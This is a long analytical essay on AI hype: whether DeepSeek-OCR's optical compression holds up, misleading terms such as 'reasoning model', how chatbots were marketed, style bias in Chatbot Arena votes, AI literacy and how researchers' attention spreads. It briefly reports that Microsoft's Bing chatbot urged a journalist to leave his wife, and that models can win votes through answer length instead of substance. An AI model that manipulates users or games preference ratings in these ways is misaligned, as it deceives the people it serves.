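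Compression was one of Karpathy's four reasons, and the only one the DeepSeek experiments addressed. The second was that an image keeps bold type, colour and pictures. The third was that a model can easily compare each part of an image with everything before and after it, whereas language models usually compare a text token only with earlier ones. Finally, images would do away with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Karpathy dislikes tokenizers, partly because two characters that look identical can become different tokens.

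Karpathy wrote the post tentatively, with many questions and maybes, and said that the model's reply would remain text. But he also wrote "maybe you'd prefer to render it", and "you" could mean either the engineer who builds the system or the person who types into it.

A discussion on the forum Hacker News began with the second reading, when one commenter asked whether people would now have to "paint a picture" each time they asked a model a question. Another replied, "He's talking about rendered text", and a third explained that software would make the image from whatever the user had typed. Others joked about talking to ChatGPT through Microsoft Paint, or photographing a printout on a wooden table.

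The blog post *DeepSeek OCR, and why I think vision eats language* took the paper to mean that "it's vastly more efficient to screenshot a document" and feed the screenshot to a model. In *deepseek just killed llms*, the newsletter writer Wes Roth wrote that traditional language models "might be obsolete", then conceded in a postscript that the headline "might be a bit dramatic".

*DeepSeek's new model sees text differently, opening new possibilities for enterprise AI* (Nolan, 2025) gave Fortune's business readers a better account of the interface, explaining that users would not have to convert their text by hand. But it also said that DeepSeek's model automatically turns text input into images. In the experiments, the model received existing images, and a product based on the idea would need extra software to turn text into images. The article quoted a former investor's hope for models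 that could take in 10 or 20 million tokens at once, but noted that DeepSeek had not shown that models can reason as well over vision tokens as over text tokens.

These examples show that the misreading occurred, but not that it was common. The Hacker News question may have been partly rhetorical, and other commenters corrected it quickly.

### Why the user need not do anything differently

When someone types "hello" into a chatbot, the software converts the word into a token and then a vector, which the person never sees. A company could replace that conversion with one that draws the word and encodes the image, and people could keep typing into the same text box. Computers already draw typed text to display it on a screen.

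*Glyph* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works this way. The user's instruction stays as text. Software turns only the accompanying long document into page images, and the model reads both together.

Taking a screenshot saves tokens only if the model's encoder has been trained to use few vision tokens, and many have not. On the document benchmark that Wei and colleagues used, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL needed an average of 3,949 vision tokens per page, and InternVL3 needed 6,790. Sending either model a picture of a page with 1,000 text tokens would have made the input several times longer. A picture can still make sense when the document is a scan or the layout matters. One Hacker News commenter found it cheaper to upload page images to a GPT model than to convert PDF files to text first.

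Salvatore Sanfilippo, commenting as antirez, put the technical issue most clearly. If pixels work better than current text tokens, he argued, the problem is how models represent text, not text itself. In that case, engineers might get the same saving by improving the text vectors, without turning text into images.

### Is the picture necessary?

Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, which they revised in April 2026, tested that possibility. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a smaller form and then reconstructs it. DeepSeek-OCR does this with text, but it takes a detour through pixels. Lee and colleagues compared three encoders, all feeding the same DeepSeek-OCR decoder and all trained on the same 500,000 passages from English Wikipedia:

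- The vision encoder from DeepSeek-OCR, with about 400 million weights, which DeepSeek had already trained on a huge number of images.
- Mean pooling, which simply averages the vectors of neighbouring text tokens. To compress tenfold, it replaces each run of ten vectors with their average. It has almost nothing to learn.
- A hierarchical encoder, a network of 13 to 92 million weights that repeatedly halves the number of text vectors. It started from random weights.

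They set three tasks. In reconstruction, the decoder had to reproduce a 1,000-token passage. In language modelling, it had to predict the next 1,000 tokens of the article. In factual recall, it had to answer questions about names, dates and other details. Another AI model had written the 9,794 question-and-answer pairs from the passages. For the second and third tasks, they added a simple baseline, truncation, which keeps only the most recent text.

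The table gives perplexity for the first two tasks and, for factual recall, the share of answers that matched exactly. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better and 1.00 is perfect. Where Lee and colleagues trained the vision encoder from two starting points, the table shows the better result.

| Method | Compression | Reconstruction (perplexity) | Language modelling (perplexity) | Factual recall (exact answers) |
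|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | None | – | 4.80 | 39.8% |
| Vision | 3.6× | 1.03 | 5.06 | 18.7% |
| Mean pooling | 4.0× | 1.04 | 5.02 | 14.1% |
| Hierarchical | 4.0× | 1.00 | 4.96 | 21.8% |
| Truncation | 3.6× | – | 5.02 | 13.4% |
| Vision | 8.6× | 1.06 | 5.18 | 10.1% |
| Mean pooling | 9.8–10× | 1.16 | 5.19 | 7.1% |
| Hierarchical | 7.9–8× | 1.00 | 5.05 | 12.5% |
| Truncation | 8.6× | – | 5.13 | 7.9% |

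The hierarchical encoder beat the vision encoder on all three tasks at both levels of compression, although it was much smaller and had no earlier training. Averaging did about as well as the vision encoder at reconstruction when compression was mild, but worse at around tenfold compression.

The language modelling result is the most damaging for optical compression. A model that saw a compressed picture of the whole passage predicted the continuation no better than a model that saw only the end of the passage. Lee and colleagues also tried keeping the last 100 tokens as text alongside a compressed picture of the whole passage, which is closer to how a product might work, but this still didn't beat truncation.

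Truncation is a strong baseline for language modeling because the next words usually depend most on the words just before them. It does badly at factual recall, where the answer may be in the discarded text. The vision encoder clearly beat truncation at recall, but one of the two direct methods always did better. Mean pooling was best at about twofold compression, and the hierarchical encoder was best from about fourfold.

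Lee and colleagues have a plausible explanation for vision's weakness. The number of vision tokens depends on the size of the image, so compressing the text more means drawing it smaller. The vision method therefore loses detail in the pixels and again in the vectors, while a direct method loses it only in the vectors.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has limits. The passages had only 1,000 tokens, but optical compression is proposed for very long texts, where truncation would discard far more. All the text came from Wikipedia, and they tested only one vision encoder. They also did each training run only once, so the gaps of 0.04 to 0.08 between vision and truncation in language modelling could be due to chance, although they point the same way at all four compression levels. The hierarchical encoder's lead is more convincing than these gaps.

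They conclude that the enthusiasm comes from "conflating OCR with compression". An OCR model is useful because the text starts out as an image. When the text is already stored as characters, rendering it as an image creates a problem that the encoder then has to solve.

### Reading the page or guessing the words

A decoder that knows English can fill in words it can't make out. To see how much DeepSeek-OCR relies on this, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, rendered the same kind of page with increasingly strange text. They replaced some words with absurd ones, shuffled the letters within others, and finally filled whole pages with random letters.

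| Text on the page | 64 vision tokens | 100 vision tokens | 256 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd word substitutions | 76.7% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The fall from about 90% to 20% that Liang and colleagues report in their summary applies only to the smallest images. With 256 vision tokens, the model still got 62% of the random text right, and it read absurd but readable sentences almost perfectly. When it failed, it tended to produce something plausible, such as "Square" for "Squeaker" or "already" for the misspelling "ayreadl".

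Other models that go straight from image to text had similar trouble. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights fell from 98% to 47%. PaddleOCR-v5, a more traditional system that separates recognising characters from modelling language, fell only from 94% to 90%.

Liang and colleagues call the accuracy on ordinary text largely "linguistic hallucination", which goes too far. Every good compression method exploits the predictable parts of its material, and random letters contain more information than English words of the same length. Relying on the predictability of English is reasonable for a novel but dangerous for serial numbers, passwords and unusual names, because the errors look like normal text and a reader may miss them.

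Liang and colleagues' question-answering test is weak evidence for their inference that compression destroyed the meaning of the text. DeepSeek-OCR scored about 20% on questions with four options, no better than guessing, while ordinary language models that received the text scored above 90%. But DeepSeek-OCR's own decoder scored only 27.7% even when they gave it the uncompressed text. The decoder was already bad at answering questions, as one might expect of a model that DeepSeek had not trained as a chatbot.

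In the last test, Liang and colleagues rendered increasingly long stories as images. Precision dropped to zero by 8,500 tokens at three of the four image sizes tested and by 10,500 at the fourth. They took this as a sign that optical compression makes the problem of long texts worse. However, they say the limit applies to each "logical image unit", which suggests that each passage went into a single image. If so, even at the largest size, each of the 400 vision tokens had to represent more than 20 text tokens, far beyond the range in which DeepSeek had reported good results.

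The collapse may also be due to the length of DeepSeek's training sequences. Wei and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so copying out a longer story meant working with a longer sequence than any in its training. That would explain why images with 64 and 400 vision tokens failed at about the same point. The collapse is a limit of this model, but it doesn't show what would happen if a better-trained model read the same story over many pages.

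### The case for optical compression

*Glyph* appeared in the same month as DeepSeek-OCR and tested what DeepSeek had left out. Cheng and colleagues took a model that could already read images and trained it further on long texts rendered as images in many styles. They then used a language model to search for the best font, page size and spacing, and finished with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

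Glyph used three to four times fewer tokens and averaged 50.6 on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, compared with 47.5 for the text model Qwen3-8B and 49.3 for GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M. It also processed long inputs up to 4.8 times faster than the text model it came from. The paper's example is *Jane Eyre*, which takes about 240,000 text tokens but only about 80,000 vision tokens, so the whole novel fits into a model with room for 128,000 tokens.

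This is good evidence that a model can work with text drawn as an image, not just copy it, if its developers train it to. But the models Glyph was compared with read uncompressed text, so the result doesn't show whether direct compression would do better, as Lee and colleagues asked. The gain is also three- to fourfold, not tenfold.

*RAGOCR* (Yu, Zhong and Zou, 2026) describes the main addition in DeepSeek's follow-up, DeepSeek-OCR 2, as a mechanism for recognising the reading order of pages with complex layouts. This makes the model better at reading documents but adds little to the argument about memory.

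*RAGOCR* dates from August 2026 and concerns systems that look up documents before they answer. Yu and colleagues turn each document into an image, and a small model chooses how sharp to make it based on its relevance to the question. On five question-answering benchmarks, their system beat the standard method by more than 15% in accuracy with one-eighth of the input tokens. Some of that gain probably comes from identifying the relevant documents, since the sharpness settings ranked documents by relevance better than a model built for ranking did. The system also beat several methods that compress text directly, which is evidence in favour of using images.

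Two studies from September 2026 suggest different conclusions. The first, *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning*, introduces Pixel Linguist II, a model that turns images of text into vectors that capture their meaning. On a document retrieval benchmark, it outperformed the older image model CLIP even after losing 80% of its vision tokens. On sentence similarity tests, it matched CLIP with 118 of 196 tokens, a cut of 40%, not the 60% reported in the paper. These results show that images of text can be heavily compressed, but CLIP is a modest baseline and also works from images.

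Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LatentPress*, compressed conversations directly into vectors and compared the results with DeepSeek-OCR. On 500 questions about past conversations, a model given the full text scored 0.490. LatentPress scored 0.504 with 7.7 times fewer tokens, while DeepSeek-OCR fell from 0.426 at mild compression to 0.312 at about ninefold compression.

LatentPress had an advantage over the images in this comparison because it compressed only the assistant's replies and left everything the user had said intact. When Xu and colleagues compressed both sides equally, their method scored only 0.06 to 0.12, well below DeepSeek-OCR. The rule about what to keep therefore accounted for most of LatentPress's performance, and a matched comparison would have applied the same rule to the images. When a different model, Qwen3-8B, read the results, DeepSeek-OCR led at mild compression,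 0.542 to 0.506.

### When the idea saves money

*When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (Ge, 2026), published in November, is the most recent test. It compares the total cost of giving the same models the same documents as text and as images. Four of the models were general-purpose ones that write a chain of thought before answering. To keep accuracy within a few points, Ge could compress the input by a factor of only 1.13 to 1.97. The models also wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as much when they read images, and companies usually charge several times more for output than for input.

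Let P be the number of input tokens and D the number of output tokens when the model reads text, and let an output token cost w times as much as an input token. Images divide the input by c and multiply the output by r. The two bills are then:

text bill = P + wD

image bill = P/c + wrD

Images are cheaper than text when (1 − 1/c) ÷ (r − 1) is greater than wD/P. For a 6,000-token document and a 300-token answer, with output priced at five times input, wD/P is 0.25. With the ratios Ge measured for Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot (c = 1.78, r = 2.06), the left side is 0.41, and images reduce the cost by about 14%. With the ratios for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (c = 1.36, r = 2.14), the left side is 0.23, and images cost slightly more than text.

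In Ge's main test, which used questions about long articles, images cut the bill by 10% to 15% for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at that price ratio, and accuracy fell by about two to three points. Images raised the bill by at least 17% for Qwen and GLM-5.3-Flash.

Blurred text does not fully explain the longer output. When Ge asked Qwen to copy out the images, it recovered 98.7% of the words. When Ge gave Kimi-K3 its own transcript of the images, its reasoning returned to normal length and its accuracy recovered. Even when DeepSeek's images used as many tokens as the text, the output was about 1.5 times as long. These models could read the words in a picture, but they used them less efficiently than words given as text.

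The results were best for long documents with short answers. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, split across many page images, costs fell by 31% to 38% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and accuracy fell by no more than five points. Accuracy therefore doesn't have to collapse near 10,000 tokens when a model reads text from images. With Kimi-K3, the savings were similar, but accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points from 32,000 tokens upwards, so a company would need to test its own model before switching.

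### What was new, useful and unsupported

Researchers had already drawn text as images for language models before October 2025. Lee and colleagues cite two earlier systems, VisInContext from 2024 and ViST from early 2025. DeepSeek built its encoder largely from existing image models and borrowed the design of the compressor. Wei and colleagues added an efficient arrangement of these parts and a measurement of how many vision tokens a page of text needs.

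DeepSeek-OCR was useful for OCR itself. On a standard document benchmark, it beat GOT-OCR2.0, which used 256 vision tokens per page, with only 100, and it beat MinerU2.0, which used nearly 7,000, with fewer than 800. It could process more than 200,000 pages a day on a single GPU, which helps companies that want to turn scanned documents into training data. Someone who dismissed the release because pictures work poorly as memory would have missed this use.

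Later evidence supports the narrower claim that reading long documents as images can save money with some models, usually with some loss of accuracy. Compressing the text directly may well work better. The paper did not imply that people would stop typing, and it did not support the claims that pixels are generally better inputs than text or that models would soon remember ten times as much with no loss of quality.

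## Why readers draw the wrong conclusion from names, wording and presentation

Readers who took DeepSeek-OCR for a new way of using chatbots were guessing how it works from a few sentences about it. Most people have to guess like this about any new model, because they see little more than some outputs, perhaps a demonstration, and a label the company chose.

Suppose a chatbot asks about a user's sick dog, which the user mentioned last week. The company's software may have added a saved note about the dog to the new conversation, or pasted in all of last week's conversation, or the company may have retrained the model on the user's messages. The question looks the same in every case. If the company calls the feature "memory", users may well picture something like retraining, because remembering an event changes a person. But a saved note doesn't change the model's weights, and the company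 could have added the same feature to a much older model.

The output doesn't settle the matter, so people rely on other clues, such as the feature's name, what they have read about it and how polished the answer looks.

### Names that describe a hope

Programmers can mislead themselves with names too. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer would like a piece of code to do. In a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

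*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes a renaming test on a program that stores the statement IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), which looks like a fact about happiness. Replacing the label STATE-OF-MIND turns the statement into IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073). The computer does exactly what it did before, but the line no longer looks like knowledge, because most of its meaning came from the reader's understanding of the English words.

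Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of benchmarks. Models beat the human scores on tests with names like the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" and the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset", and headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the human scores typically came from paid online workers, and models could often find statistical shortcuts to the right answers. The tests did not justify those headlines, although language models have improved a lot since then.

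LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, focus more on who gains from such names. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technical term in a way that evokes its richer everyday meaning while keeping the option of denying that meaning later. One of their examples is "agent", which in everyday speech means something with intentions and sometimes moral responsibility. An AI agent, on their narrow description, is a program that repeatedly generates text, calls tools and stores the results until it meets a stopping condition.

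LaCroix and colleagues' concept of misleading terminology doesn't require an intention to deceive. It applies when the misunderstanding is foreseeable and ambiguous words help researchers get funding, publication and publicity. This is realistic, since many researchers use these words sincerely, but it also makes the concept hard to apply. They cite a paper with a footnote explaining that words like "thought" and "deception" imply no human-like mechanism or consciousness. They treat the footnote as a sign of the practice, but a scrupulous researcher would write the same one, so the text alone doesn't show whether the writer is clarifying a term or preparing a defence against criticism.

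### What "reasoning" can mean

LaCroix and colleagues point out that the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", yet its title says the method "Elicits Reasoning". Someone who hears that DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model could take that to mean at least four things.

| Possible meaning | Evidence it needs | What the evidence on R1 and R1-Zero supports |
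|---|---|---|
| The model writes intermediate text before its answer | A look at the output | True |
| Training it to work this way produces more correct answers | Tests of the same model before and after training | Strong support: R1-Zero's accuracy rose sharply during training |
| The text is an accurate record of how the model reached its answer | Experiments that alter the text and check whether the answer changes | Readable text is not enough, since DeepSeek trained R1 on examples that people had rewritten to sound natural |
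| The model deliberates consciously, as a person does | No agreed test | A benchmark score does not settle it |

If DeepSeek had called R1 a "G0034 model", nobody would have inferred conscious deliberation from the name, but the score would have been just as high. Renaming therefore helps to separate the achievement from the associations. LaCroix and colleagues don't quite manage this separation themselves when they refer to the "alleged improvement" on benchmarks. DeepSeek's tests of R1-Zero leave little doubt that the improvement was real. A reader who dismisses it because the model "only" writes extra text makes as big a mistake as one who imagines a mind at work. (The same goes for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose name describes both a design and an ability.)

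LaCroix and colleagues make a conceptual argument that they did not test on readers. People plausibly expect more of a "reasoning model" than of a "model that writes notes first", but LaCroix and colleagues did not measure how much more.

### How companies and newspapers described chatbots

Bareis studied the wider story around chatbots between November 2022 and August 2024, rather than single terms. He examined the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions, and public statements by 17 technology figures, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. From several hundred search results, he also selected 86 New York Times articles that focused on what chatbots could do. He interpreted the metaphors, motifs and narratives in this material and found four building blocks of the hype.

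Bareis uses the term "strategic ignorance" to describe how companies presented chatbots as knowledge models. An early ChatGPT page invited users to "Ask me anything!", and Meta used almost the same line for its chatbot. The pages for Google's Gemini, IBM's WatsonX and Mistral's Le Chat were more restrained. Bareis objects that a language model predicts likely sequences of words, and that the first version of ChatGPT could not look anything up. Users who thought of it as an encyclopedia would assume that its fluent answers came from stored, checked facts, and might believe invented ones.

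The objection is sound, but Bareis overstates it by writing that ChatGPT at first never "contained" any information and that all its text is "always fictional". A model can learn many facts by learning to predict text. In OpenAI's launch example, ChatGPT got the year of Columbus's death right without looking it up. The model did have knowledge, but the invitation to ask "anything" misled people about how reliable that knowledge was.

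The second building block is "the weird and eerie". Musk called ChatGPT "scary good", and the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The third is "the battle", a story of technology giants racing one another. Bareis found that the newspaper pushed this image harder than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

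Bareis's last building block is "crossing the line of the normal", which means presenting AI as either salvation or apocalypse. The main examples are two open letters from 2023. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the other ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis argues that such warnings drew attention to chatbots and away from present problems, such as misinformation and the power of a few companies. That may be so, but a study of rhetoric can't determine whether the warnings were exaggerated, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

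A close reading of texts can show which descriptions were used and by whom, but not what the audience believed. Bareis used this method to trace the racing metaphor more to journalists than to executives. Bareis also describes the public as a "complicit bystander", but has no data on readers or users, many of whom may have formed their opinion by trying ChatGPT or hearing about it from a friend. The articles also come from one American newspaper. To connect the wording to people's beliefs, researchers would have to ask people or watch what they choose.

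### Do people prefer better answers or better-looking ones?

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models, has collected such choices on a large scale. A visitor types a question, sees two answers from unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them.

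A model could earn votes by writing long answers full of headings. The site therefore introduced "style control" in 2024, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes as asking what people would prefer if every model had the same style. In simplified form:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

The program estimates the models' strengths and γ, the weight of style, from the votes. For length, the difference in style is (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B). If two models are equally strong but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, the difference is 0.5. If γ were also 0.5, the log-odds would be 0.25, and A would win about 56% of the votes because of its length alone. Without style control, A would rank as the more capable model.

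In that analysis, length had more influence than any other style feature, including headings, lists and bold type. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, also ranks length above formatting. The effect varies by task. In *VisionArena* (2024), which applies the method to questions about images, style control changed the rankings most visibly for captions, and models such as InternVL dropped sharply. Chatbot Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025.

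*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, covering 116 models. It adds measures of readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and finds that bold type and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. This may still be consistent with the earlier results, because many of these features overlap. A longer answer has more room for bold phrases, for example, so the apparent importance of each feature depends on which others the analysis includes.

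All of these results come from statistical adjustment, and the answers being compared differed in content as well as style. A long answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains a useful step that the short one lacks, and the adjustment can't fully separate the two. Style control may therefore discount some real quality along with the padding. A cleaner experiment would strip the formatting from a copy of an answer and show each version to randomly chosen people.

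Researchers also cannot use votes on unnamed models to detect a placebo effect, in which people rate a system more highly, or even perform better with it, because they expect it to be good. To detect one, they would have to give everyone the same model and tell only some people that it was a breakthrough.

### Are people who know less about AI keener on it?

The most detailed evidence only partly supports the assumption that people who understand AI least are the most impressed by it. This evidence comes from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), where "literacy" means objective knowledge, usually measured with a quiz of 17 or 25 questions, and "receptivity" means willingness to use AI. In six of the paper's seven studies, people or countries with lower literacy were more receptive overall. The last column of the table,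 calculated from the published test statistics, gives the share of the differences in receptivity that literacy accounts for on its own.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | 36% |
| 2 | 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 8% |
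| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | 4% |

The link among individuals is modest, and in Study 5 it is tiny. The large figure for countries partly reflects economic development. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for development, the coefficient shrank by about 40% but remained statistically significant.

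One proposed explanation is that AI seems more magical to people with lower AI literacy. People with low scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe, and in the statistical analysis these feelings accounted for part of their receptivity. Study 7 tested this explanation by randomly assigning 1,006 people to judge different kinds of task. For tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, people with lower literacy were again keener on AI. For tasks such as fact-checking, people with higher literacy were keener.

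The most important result for hype comes from Study 5. People with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI than others were, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. This suggests that people can find a technology enchanting without thinking it especially competent, not that those who know less about AI overestimate what it can do.

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy but did not change it, so their results don't show whether a course on AI would make anyone less enthusiastic. Only Study 3 asked about real use, and *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyses its data. Tully and colleagues had averaged the answers about five tools, although for each tool except writing assistants, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it.

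When Inouzhe Valdes separated the tools, most of the link came from those four: image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. For each standard deviation increase in literacy, the odds of having tried such a tool fell by 32%. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, they fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance. With the original study's control variables, the link for writing assistants was stronger, and significant on some measures, so Inouzhe Valdes does not conclude that it is zero. The reanalysis covers one of the seven studies and does not test the explanation by magic, but it weakens the claim for ChatGPT, the product that started the craze.

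### Experts get it wrong too

Professionals did not foresee these results. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those with higher AI literacy. The journal's publisher, the American Marketing Association, later overstated the finding in the title of its 2025 article, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*. The title leaves out that the pattern reverses for some tasks, and it refers to adoption although the research mostly measured stated preferences.

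AI researchers have started many exaggerated stories themselves. In 1958, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network it was sponsoring to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Mitchell also quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. She argues that experts make such claims because they share the public's intuitions. They treat success on a narrow task as the first step towards general intelligence. Their shorthand, such as saying that a program "thought" it would win, can also affect how they think about the program.

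Thais places much of the responsibility on the research community and cites a Go-playing system whose developers called it "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge". The second phrase was technically defensible because the system learned by playing against itself, not from records of human games. But people had written its rules and designed its training, which readers would not know from the phrase alone, so a journalist who repeated it accurately would still have misled the public.

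Others can also exaggerate a claim later, when they report it. Karpathy hedged repeatedly in his post about DeepSeek-OCR, but a newsletter writer announced the death of language models. Thais notes that researchers complain that their work loses nuance once it reaches the press.

These examples show that experts can start hype, but not how often they do, because critics tend to collect the most embarrassing quotations. Surveys give a fairer picture of the profession. Mitchell reports that in surveys from 2016 and 2018, the median AI researcher saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060, a much more cautious forecast than Simon's. Counting promotional language in large samples of abstracts also avoids relying on famous cases.

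Expert critics of hype can also underestimate AI models. In 2024, Thais judged that large language models were "perhaps of limited practical utility" because of their flaws. By 2026, leading systems were matching specialists on PhD-level science questions.

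## How attention to a new AI paper or model spreads

Most people who hear about a new AI paper don't read it. They see the abstract, a post about the abstract, a news story, or a report that a share price has fallen. At each step somebody decides what to pass on, and researchers have measured some of those decisions. Papers with bold wording or mentions by popular accounts tend to get more attention and citations, but it is much harder to show that the wording or the mentions are the cause.

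### How bold is an abstract?

An abstract may make strong claims because its writers like strong claims or because their results are strong. To separate these causes, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, compared real abstracts with others that somebody could have written about the same results. They used 8,485 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the method has four steps:

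1. A language model extracts the methods, experiments and results and leaves out the narrative.
2. A language model writes 30 new abstracts from this material, each about as long as the original and each in a different persona. The personas include a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" and the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.
3. GPT-4o compares the real abstract with each of the 30 and picks the one that makes stronger claims.
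4. The Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank chatbots, turns the wins and losses into a score.

An abstract that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The scores ran from −4.7 to 4.5. To check GPT-4o's judgments, Qiu and colleagues asked 42 people with computer science degrees to judge a sample of pairs, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of them.

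Each extra point of rhetorical strength was associated with about 24 more citations (plausible range roughly 12 to 37, based on the standard error), after adjusting for the reviewers' average score, the subfield and the year. It was also associated with about three more posts in news outlets and blogs. An extra point from the reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations, but reviewers use a different scale, so we can't use the ratio of 24 to 89 to judge how much style matters relative to quality.

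The reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with the rhetorical strength of the abstract (−0.015). Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers read the whole paper, while a wider audience often reads only the abstract. That is plausible, but they had no data on who read what. They also did not adjust for the fame of a paper's authors. Researchers at famous laboratories may write more boldly and would collect more citations anyway.

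A bold abstract is not necessarily hype, since the results may justify it. When Qiu and colleagues had a language model rate overclaiming on a scale from 1 to 10, papers with higher ratings tended to have fewer citations. Most of the ratings were 2 or 3, so the measure is crude, but readers may be rewarding ambition more than exaggeration.

### More sensational words

Average rhetorical strength fell slightly between 2018 and 2022, then rose sharply after 2023. To see whether AI writing tools were responsible, Qiu and colleagues divided 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by rhetorical strength and used a statistical method to estimate how much of each group's text AI wrote. The estimate was 9.0% for the mildest group and 20.9% for the boldest.

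The method probably did not mistake bold writing for AI writing, because it found almost no AI text in abstracts from 2017 to 2023, however bold they were. Two-thirds of the personas also produced bolder abstracts than the human originals, even though some of the personas were meant to be cautious.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that AI tools largely drove the increase. Their evidence makes it likely that the tools contributed, but it doesn't show that they were the main cause. Writers who already liked bold claims may have been quicker to adopt the tools, and the method estimates AI use for groups of papers, not individual ones.

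A simpler count shows the same trend at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. The increase is about 50%, but it adds only roughly one word to a 200-word abstract. The rate rose more slowly in preprints outside machine learning.

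Researchers outside AI have also changed their style. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth counted how often 139 promotional words appeared in the abstracts of 17 million journal articles. Use of these words had risen since 2000 in all 23 fields, and faster since 2023. The list includes "novel", "robust" and "significant", which are sometimes accurate, so the count measures a change in style, not the share of false claims.

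### Likes, stars and two influential accounts

Researchers often hear about a paper from a post on X, formerly Twitter, but the number of likes on the post is a poor guide to how much researchers later use the paper. Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, compared likes on tweets from 2010 to 2019 with citations one year later. They first removed the 30 most active bots, because nine of the ten most active accounts were bots, which had posted about 58% of the tweets.

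The researchers used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Among papers with at least one like, the correlation between likes and later citations was only 0.035. For stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark a project with a star, the correlation with later citations was 0.272 among papers with at least one star. For AI papers from 2024 and 2025, it was 0.374.

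Stars may be the better guide because the people who give them usually have a practical interest in the code. But even 0.374 is a loose relationship, and people can fake stars. The Twitter data are also old, so they may not describe how AI researchers use X now.

A count of likes also gives every account equal weight, although a few reach a large share of the field. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for people with large audiences who regularly post about other researchers' new papers. Only two accounts qualified, AK's and Aran Komatsuzaki's. Half of the papers appeared on these accounts within 24 hours of release.

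Weissburg and colleagues collected more than 8,000 of the shared papers and paired as many as they could with similar papers that the accounts had not shared. The papers in each pair came from the same conference or journal and the same year, and were close in topic, number of authors, and how often other researchers had cited those authors. The median paper shared by AK had 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

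The paper's summary describes these differences as "2-3 times higher", but the ratios are 1.7 and 2.6. The lower ratio covers far more papers, 6,890 of AK's compared with 955 of Komatsuzaki's.

### Choosing good papers or making them popular

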